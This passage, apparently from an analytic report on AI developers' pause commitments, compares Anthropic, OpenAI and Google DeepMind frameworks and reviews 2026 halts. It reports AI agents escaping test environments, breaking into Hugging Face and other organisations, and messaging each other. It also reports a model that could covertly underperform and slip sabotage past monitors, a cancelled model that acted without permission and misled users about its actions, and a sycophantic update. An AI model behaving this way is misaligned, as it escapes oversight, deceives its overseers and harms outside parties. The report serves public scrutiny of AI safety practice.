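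Karnofsky replies that he always expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that his earlier writing presented such commitments as a route to regulation and openly discussed escape clauses. He accepts that the complaints about broken promises are probably partly true, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Both accounts could be true, because Karnofsky may have been careful while others at the company were not. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment to pause was binding and failed to correct it.

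Habryka is right about the formal position, since Anthropic's board could approve changes to the policy. But "commits to nothing" goes a little too far. If a company can revoke a promise only in public, people will notice when it does and trust it less. In the first of his two posts on version 3, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied, and that this will make coordination between companies and governments harder. He also thanks the company for saying so in advance. The loss of trust was real, but the prospect of it was not enough to make Anthropic keep the promise.

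Williams and Freund had doubted all along that Anthropic would pause. They think it could keep the promise and honour it, keep it but use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third option because it is honest, and they value the new reports. But they say that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that a Risk Report disclosing unacceptable danger will not cause as much alarm as a broken promise to pause.

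Their list leaves out some intermediate options, such as promising a pause of fixed length or letting an outside body decide whether the escape clause applies. Williams and Freund themselves suggest minimum spending on the roadmap's goals and a board vote before the company releases models above a certain capability. It is better for a company to admit that its commitment is weak than to pretend otherwise, but admitting it does not make the company more likely to pause.

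### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word theirs

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework said that if a model reached "Critical" capability, the most dangerous level, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this allows development to resume once the safeguards are specified, which could be before they work.

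The same version let OpenAI lower its own requirements if it confirmed that another developer had released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It first had to judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly acknowledge the change, and it had to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions make this exception harder to abuse than Anthropic's 2024 clause, mainly because OpenAI would break its own rule if it used the exception without saying so.

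The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focused on release. When a model reached a "critical capability level", the company would make it generally available only after an internal governance body had found the safety case adequate. The framework also presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

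| Policy | Trigger | Required action | Who may waive it | When work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | Model passes a threshold before the safeguards are ready | Pause | Anthropic, through the escape clause or an amendment | Safeguards are in place |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026), clear lead | Highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed | Anthropic, if it decides its lead has gone, or by amendment | Strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
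| Anthropic 3.4 (2026), careful competitors | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay as needed | Anthropic, which judges the evidence, or by amendment | Safeguards match or exceed the competitors' |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Model reaches Critical capability | Halt further development | OpenAI's leadership, which may also adjust safeguards under the competitor clause | Safeguards meeting a Critical standard are specified |
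| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Model reaches a critical capability level | Withhold general release | The company, which decides whether to follow the framework | Governance body finds the safety case adequate |

In every row, the company that would lose money by stopping also decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether work may resume. OpenAI's rule is the clearest about what must happen, because it names the action and allows no milder response. Its weak point is the trigger, because someone at OpenAI must first decide that a model is Critical.

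### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

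These sums are tiny for the companies concerned. Anthropic's market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of its value. The laws work mainly through publicity, by giving an official the power to say that a company broke its commitments.

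Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework is the weaker of the two and does not bind the company at all on internal deployment. If he is right, the company could break a promise in its better-known policy without breaking a legally enforceable one.

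The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures that can include restricting or withdrawing the model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, enough to affect a decision. The company still judges first whether the risks are acceptable, but a regulator can challenge that judgement.

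Anthropic argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the pace of AI progress means transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that governments should do more.

### Whether companies keep written promises

The broadest check on conduct covers an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 on matters such as testing, security and research into social harms. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to grade 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

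The method relies on public information, so a company that kept a promise without publicizing it would score the same as one that ignored it. This matters most for security, where companies have good reasons not to disclose what they do. None of the eight commitments was a promise to halt. Still, the scores show that companies that signed the same text later behaved very differently.

In October 2024, Anthropic itself reported four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy. It finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the tests the policy named. Some of its tests omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. It also changed the rules, extending the interval between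 tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin.

Anthropic's record on its roadmap goals is similar, with some met, some postponed and some abandoned. Anthropic (2026) reports there that it finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards ahead of schedule, and that the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. The company postponed the first phase of an ambitious security project from May to September. In October it retired a goal on checking that its models follow their published principles, having tested its arguments less extensively than it had intended. The goals are not binding, so none of these shortfalls counts as a breach.

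A written commitment can at most define in advance what would count as breaking it. The 2023 policy was clear enough for Anthropic to report being three days late. The current policy is less clear where the stakes are higher. Under it, Anthropic will keep comprehensive records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats once the threshold for automated research is met. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, but the roadmap's target date for moving towards this safeguard is 1 January 2027. The policy sets no deadline for having the safeguard in place and does not require work to stop in the meantime, so there is no way to tell whether the seven-week gap is a breach.

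## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026: warnings, pauses and releases

The first real case under OpenAI's rule for Critical models arose in August 2026 and concerned Astra, the company's most capable line of models, which sits above a cheaper line called Sol. Between July and November, OpenAI halted or restricted work on its best models three times. It released GPT-6 Astra, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and then released GPT-6.2 Astra. The record is unusually full because OpenAI published a good deal about these decisions as it made them, but most of it comes from the company itself.

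### July: a break-in and the first halt

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An internal research model carried out most of the break-in, and Astra was not involved.

The warning had taken weeks to reach anyone who would act on it. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission and signs that they were leaving messages for each other. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the messages meant. Staff repaired the affected service, the tests restarted within days, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. An OpenAI security alert led to a wider investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed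 the attack. OpenAI was not running its monitors of models' reasoning on these tests. It later estimated that its expanded monitoring system, in place by late August, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI moved quickly after that, and on 20 July it shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It brought the service back with heavy restrictions. Staff then reviewed the affected research workloads one at a time to decide which could restart. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. That pause lasted two weeks.

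### August: a capability OpenAI could not rule out

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Nobody had yet shown that Astra could do either, but the evidence no longer supported the claim that it couldn't, and that is enough for a safety case to fail.

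OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that fell short of a new set of controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of the model's reasoning. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

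A month later, OpenAI published figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) showing that the restriction did little to slow the company as a whole. In the week after 7 August, computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models' share of the hardware rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

These numbers imply that total use fell by about 2%. If Astra-class models had been using an amount A, their use fell by 0.592A and other models' use rose by about 0.50A. That rise was 17.2% of the other models' earlier use, which must have been about 2.9A. The total therefore fell from roughly 3.93A to 3.84A. OpenAI also concludes that researchers found other uses for the hardware.

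So the August restriction was a weaker signal than the word "pause" suggests, because OpenAI gave up less. It still had a cost, since a late flagship product can lose a company more money than idle chips would. The July halt disrupted more computing work, as total reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller-scale training, checked the safeguards and gathered more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. It also said that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it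 monitored.

### Restart, rating and release

The large run was still on hold on 26 August and restarted on 28 August. OpenAI explained the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In the same post, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model to reach that level, and judged that the model's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release it.

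The evidence for that judgement was substantial. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, modelled on the July break-in, that gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs where it was told to develop exploits, while Astra never tried.

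These results depend on the assumption that Astra behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it could sometimes get sabotage past the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had mostly seen this when it instructed the model to evade detection. But Transformer, an AI news site, quoted the company's technical documentation as saying that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked.

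The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had called Astra its best-aligned model yet. OpenAI's tests and the institute's measured different situations, so both results may be correct, but together they make a weaker case for release than OpenAI's results alone.

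On 1 September, OpenAI would not say when it would release GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released the model two days later, keeping the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. Customers on the $20-a-month plan had the model about a day after launch, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. Only 27 days had passed since OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical. The company wrote that it had delayed parts of the work over "several weeks", but it had never published a release date, so nobody outside the company can check how late the model was.

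### Did a partial pause comply with the rule?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. If that version still applied in August 2026, whether OpenAI complied depends on what counts as reaching the Critical level and as a halt.

OpenAI presented the slowdown as following its framework. Axios reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework. The framework's wording partly supports this. Astra had no Critical rating until 1 September, so the duty to halt had arguably not begun. The rule also required only that safeguards be specified, and OpenAI listed them on 7 August, the morning after it reached its conclusion, so a compulsory halt could have lasted less than a day.

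The argument against counting this as a halt is that OpenAI kept working on the model under better security. In the week after the announcement, Astra-class training was still using about two-fifths of its earlier computing power. Waiting for a formal rating also gave OpenAI 25 days in which it could develop a model that it suspected was Critical. On this view, OpenAI should have had to show that the model was not Critical before developing it further.

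OpenAI probably kept to the letter of its rule, but it did less than most readers would expect from the word "halt". However, it did more than the Critical rule required when it paused in July, before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical. The break-in led OpenAI to stop, which suggests that a public and embarrassing incident influenced its conduct more than its written threshold did. By 18 August the company was writing that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

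### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another internal research model bypassed its internet restrictions during training and consulted a public chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI's procedure gave responders 30 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours because staff were confused about what to do and were relying on an automatic stop that did not happen.

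Detection had improved greatly since the spring, when almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and a serious response. This time the failure was in carrying out the stop, which is harder than it looks.

The model was supposed to have no access to the live internet, so an assumption behind the training run's safety had proved false. OpenAI responded more broadly than it had in August. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company had paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

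The length of this pause is unclear. OpenAI later counted 11 days up to the restart on 1 October, which puts the start on the day of the incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September about other agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites. OpenAI may have stopped some work at once and the rest later, in which case the full pause lasted closer to six days than eleven.

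OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Outsiders cannot test that confidence, so OpenAI's actions during the pause are better evidence. It had teams of agents try to break out of its isolated research environments, using code and hints from researchers. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company statement in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the September incident.

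OpenAI then resumed training, saying it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This standard is modest because it allows routes that are difficult or that the monitors would notice. It may be reasonable for a system that cannot be disconnected entirely. But OpenAI did not publish the standard until 23 October, three weeks after training restarted.

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, argued that the pause should have followed the July incident. His argument is strong because OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, after judging that it had met its new requirements, and within a month a model had reached the internet again, though it may not have come from that run. According to Exame, the company had also acknowledged that it should have reacted sooner to containment failures.

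OpenAI did pause in July, however, and it attacked its own defences during that pause too. Those tests missed the gap that the model used in September. OpenAI might have found it with a longer pause, but only if it had also searched harder. The monitoring that caught the September incident so quickly came out of the July work. Ladish seems right about the scope of the first pause, but it is less certain what a wider one would have prevented.

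### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

While that pause was still on, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was risky, and misled users about its actions. OpenAI said that this was not the model in the 20 September incident and that the cancellation was separate from the pause.

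Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the new model did write better than GPT-6 Astra and was less inclined to give up when a task got hard. It also reports that Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and respect for limits. OpenAI found the problem through its own tests and held back an improved product that was close to launch.

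Holding it back also left OpenAI with an ageing flagship model. After GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding benchmarks and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed it on an overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). In November, GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 points on that index, Gemini 60 and Fable 65.

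Even so, a company that cared little about safety might have made the same choice. Customers do not want a model that misreports its own work, so the fault was partly a quality problem. A Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* mentions that OpenAI launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference, so the company still had a new model to sell. It also hoped to reuse the underlying Astra model in later versions. The decision is real evidence of willingness to halt, but its likelihood ratio is probably below the 4 that the worked example gave to a costly halt.

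OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news of the cancellation and a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so neither the cancellation nor the pauses had deterred investors.

There is little evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra met the bar. OpenAI's technical documentation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting such results plainly but doubts that its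 precautions would be enough "if it mattered most". In the press accounts, Jain described the bar without giving a figure. GPT-6.2 may well have been a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, but outsiders cannot tell whether it met the same bar or OpenAI lowered it.

### How the response chain performed

| Warning | Who or what detected it | Length of the halt | Known cost | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
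| Hugging Face break-in | An internal team in late May, then a security alert on 19 July | Two weeks for models meant for release; largest run held until 28 August | Sharp fall in reinforcement learning | New security and alignment requirements, which OpenAI wrote during the halt |
| Possible Critical capability, 6 August | Internal tests | Partial; release 27 days after the announcement | Astra-class training down 59.2%, total down about 2% | Stricter controls, which OpenAI listed as the restriction began |
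| Internet access, 20 September | Monitoring system, within 15 minutes | 11 days by OpenAI's count | Main training and internal use stopped | Confidence in additional safeguards, which OpenAI announced during the pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's test results | Internal safety team | Release cancelled; successor 50 days later | Seven more weeks with an older flagship | An internal bar, with no figure in the press accounts |

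The second and fourth warnings are the most informative about OpenAI's willingness to act. Both came from internal tests, and the company could have kept them quiet for at least a while. Instead it delayed one model and cancelled another. In the other two cases, an agent had already reached systems outside the company, which made it harder for OpenAI to carry on as normal.

It is less clear who made these decisions. In its posts, OpenAI says "we" and names no person or committee behind any of the halts or restarts. Jain explained the GPT-6.1 decision in public, but she may not have made it. After the July break-in, the company promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, so the old rules were presumably somewhat unclear.

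The estimated probability that the next warning will lead to a halt depends heavily on which warnings one counts. The table lists four warnings and, on a generous count, four halts, so Laplace's rule gives 5/6, or 83%. But news of the late-May sighting never reached the right people, and testing resumed after the 5 July incident before anyone understood the problem. Counting those as two more warnings without an adequate response lowers the estimate to 5/8, or 63%. If August's partial pause doesn't count as a halt either, the estimate falls to 50%. Outsiders know about the two early failures only because OpenAI published them after a break-in that it could not hide, and there may be others.

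The weakest step each time was the last one, holding until the problem was fixed. OpenAI set the conditions for restarting when each halt was under way or about to begin, and then decided for itself whether it had met them. Some of this is unavoidable, because nobody can say what repair is needed before finding the fault. The conditions also had some force, since OpenAI had to fix flaws found in the September exercise before restarting. But a company losing time to its rivals has a strong reason to choose a standard it can reach soon, and no outsider had the power to object. When OpenAI announced the October restart, the models had already been back in training for three weeks. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had just reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production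 safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

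## Other cases in which developers held back, withdrew or carried on

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had made some of its own testers uneasy, and withdrew it within days. Unlike the Astra halts, this withdrawal came when millions of people were already using the product.

### Withdrawing something people already use

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, which it finished rolling out on 25 April. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The new version had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the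 launch process measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the expert testers' concerns, and later described this as the wrong call.

The trial with users was a poor check for sycophancy because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI counted their approval as evidence that there was no problem. It had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped cause the sycophancy by weakening the signal that had been holding it back.

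OpenAI responded quickly once complaints spread. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gave up little by rolling back, since the previous version was ready and customers lost only a few days' worth of changes. It then promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later is at least consistent with that promise.

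Other companies have withdrawn products in much the same way. In November 2022, Meta released an online demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, and took it down about three days later, after scientists showed that it wrote fluent nonsense. The model stayed available for download. In February 2024, Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users posted historically absurd images, such as racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. The feature stayed off for about six months, a long time for this field, but the rest of Gemini kept running.

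The record of xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is less reassuring. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. The company temporarily stopped it from posting text replies, apologised and said it had removed the faulty code. But it launched its next flagship model, Grok 4, the day after the posts.

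### Two warnings from staff

In early 2023, Google had to decide whether to launch Bard, its first answer to ChatGPT. Public anger played no part in the decision. Bloomberg reported that April that employees who tried Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that one had asked the company not to launch it. One tester found that its advice on landing a plane would often lead to a crash. According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's head of AI governance overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team that found Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. In both accounts, people with the power to stop the launch received the warning and went ahead.

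In February 2025, Anthropic slightly delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a staff warning. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, reports that members of the safety team told chief executive Dario Amodei shortly before the launch that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it.

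This is one of the better pieces of evidence in the record, even though the delay was short. The warning was internal, nobody outside was demanding action, the decision-maker is named, and he had a good commercial reason to approve the model. Work resumed because new tests resolved the original concern. The case was easy in one respect, because a week of testing was enough to settle the matter. Amodei called the delay painful, and three months of ambiguous results would have been much more painful.

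### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back a model for far longer in 2026. Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic reports in the model's system card (technical documentation) that, for the first time, it reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide use inside the company. Staff got the model on 24 February, the day Anthropic's new policy removed the promise to pause. Further testing showed that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

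No written rule required Anthropic to restrict its best model. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company had judged catastrophic risk to be low. This suggests that Anthropic's leaders are willing to hold back more than the policy requires, but they could also have sold the model without violating the policy.

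Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In October, Amodei told a critic that Anthropic had waited for stronger cyber safeguards and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The release came nine weeks after the April announcement and about 15 weeks after internal use began, but ordinary testing would have taken up some of those 15 weeks.

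R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power, as well as caution, probably shaped the decision. Anthropic had just stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software, and its chat service had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, with about 27 hours of disruption. A company that cannot serve a large new model to everyone gives up less by restricting it. This explanation fits the timing but does not explain the choice of partners, since a company that was only short of hardware would have had little reason to favour cyber defenders. The restriction is probably still good evidence that Anthropic was willing to hold back, though it probably gave up less than Amodei's account implies.

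### When the government gives the order

Three days after the June release, Anthropic cut off every customer from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the US government had ordered Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 had returned worldwide.

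This was the most drastic withdrawal of a commercial model among these cases, but it is almost no evidence about whether Anthropic would have chosen it, because a company that never intended to halt would also have obeyed. It does show that Anthropic's engineers can remove its leading products worldwide at short notice, and that the business survives when they do. That is useful evidence about carrying out a decision, which went badly at OpenAI in September.

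Officials also intervened at OpenAI. They found that GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those behind the restrictions on Anthropic, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and divide the model into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). Because OpenAI was forced to delay, the delay is not evidence of voluntary caution.

### Halts during training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes several halts that year that customers could not have noticed. In February, staff saw Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training, went back to a version from before the habit appeared, and changed the tasks that had taught it.

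A broader problem emerged in the spring, when Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and let each one back only after repairing it. Anthropic does not report that training itself stopped.

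In the same post, the company admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This matters as much as the halts, because the company had the warnings and people well below the chief executive failed to act on them.

Anthropic also paused work after learning that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It searched for such incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found break-ins at three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident days later. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement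 learning for several weeks. Most of that training had restarted by the end of August, but some environments still awaited human review.

Press accounts made this pause sound larger than it was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models, but Anthropic described pausing only in the riskier environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that such steps were a good start but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. His complaint applies to almost every case here, since the companies decided what to do only after problems had begun.

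### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced the largest set of voluntary delays yet. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models and, separately, limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

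Amodei said that no incident or specific concern lay behind the pretraining delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic will accept a delay for safety, but is only indirect evidence that it would respond to a failed safety case. The pause on releases is more relevant, though the headlines focused on the six-week delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as explaining that the filters meant to catch misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company held back products because a claim about safeguards had fallen short, which is closer to responding to a failed safety case.

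People disagree about how much the six weeks matter. Amodei called the delay "substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the postponed run will presumably start with better methods.

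Amodei was describing Anthropic's position against its competitors, while Lifland was describing the date at which AI becomes dangerous, so they could both be right. The commercial loss matters for judging the company's willingness to halt, because a sacrifice can be sincere and still achieve little. But that loss is connected to the delay in dangerous AI. If research carries on and the next model arrives only slightly later or slightly better than planned, Anthropic gives up less than six weeks of its lead.

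The same group thinks a less prominent part of the announcement could have more effect. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research into more capable models. If Anthropic kept this rule as AI took over more of the research, the group expects that the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic has adopted the rule only as an experiment.

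Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough to begin pretraining. The newsletter also found the delay in Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, where the company wrote that it had "recently" put off pretraining for more than a month. This makes the delay more credible, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. It also means the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei presented it as a step towards the laws he was proposing. In between, on 9 November, Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos.

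In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also makes a much larger promise, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He names no finding that would change his mind, and Zvi Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would come to realise that safe AI was impossible. The delay was never meant to test that promise. Amodei (2026) had written in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

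### Where no halt is on record

On 18 September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May. Meta's Muse model also got into another company's systems during a test, which Meta attributed to a misconfiguration at Irregular, the firm running the test. KTVU's timeline of the year's incidents mentions no pause at either company, but it also omits Anthropic's August pause, so it is weak evidence that Google and Meta carried on as before. None of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI is publicly known to have halted a frontier model because of a dangerous capability.

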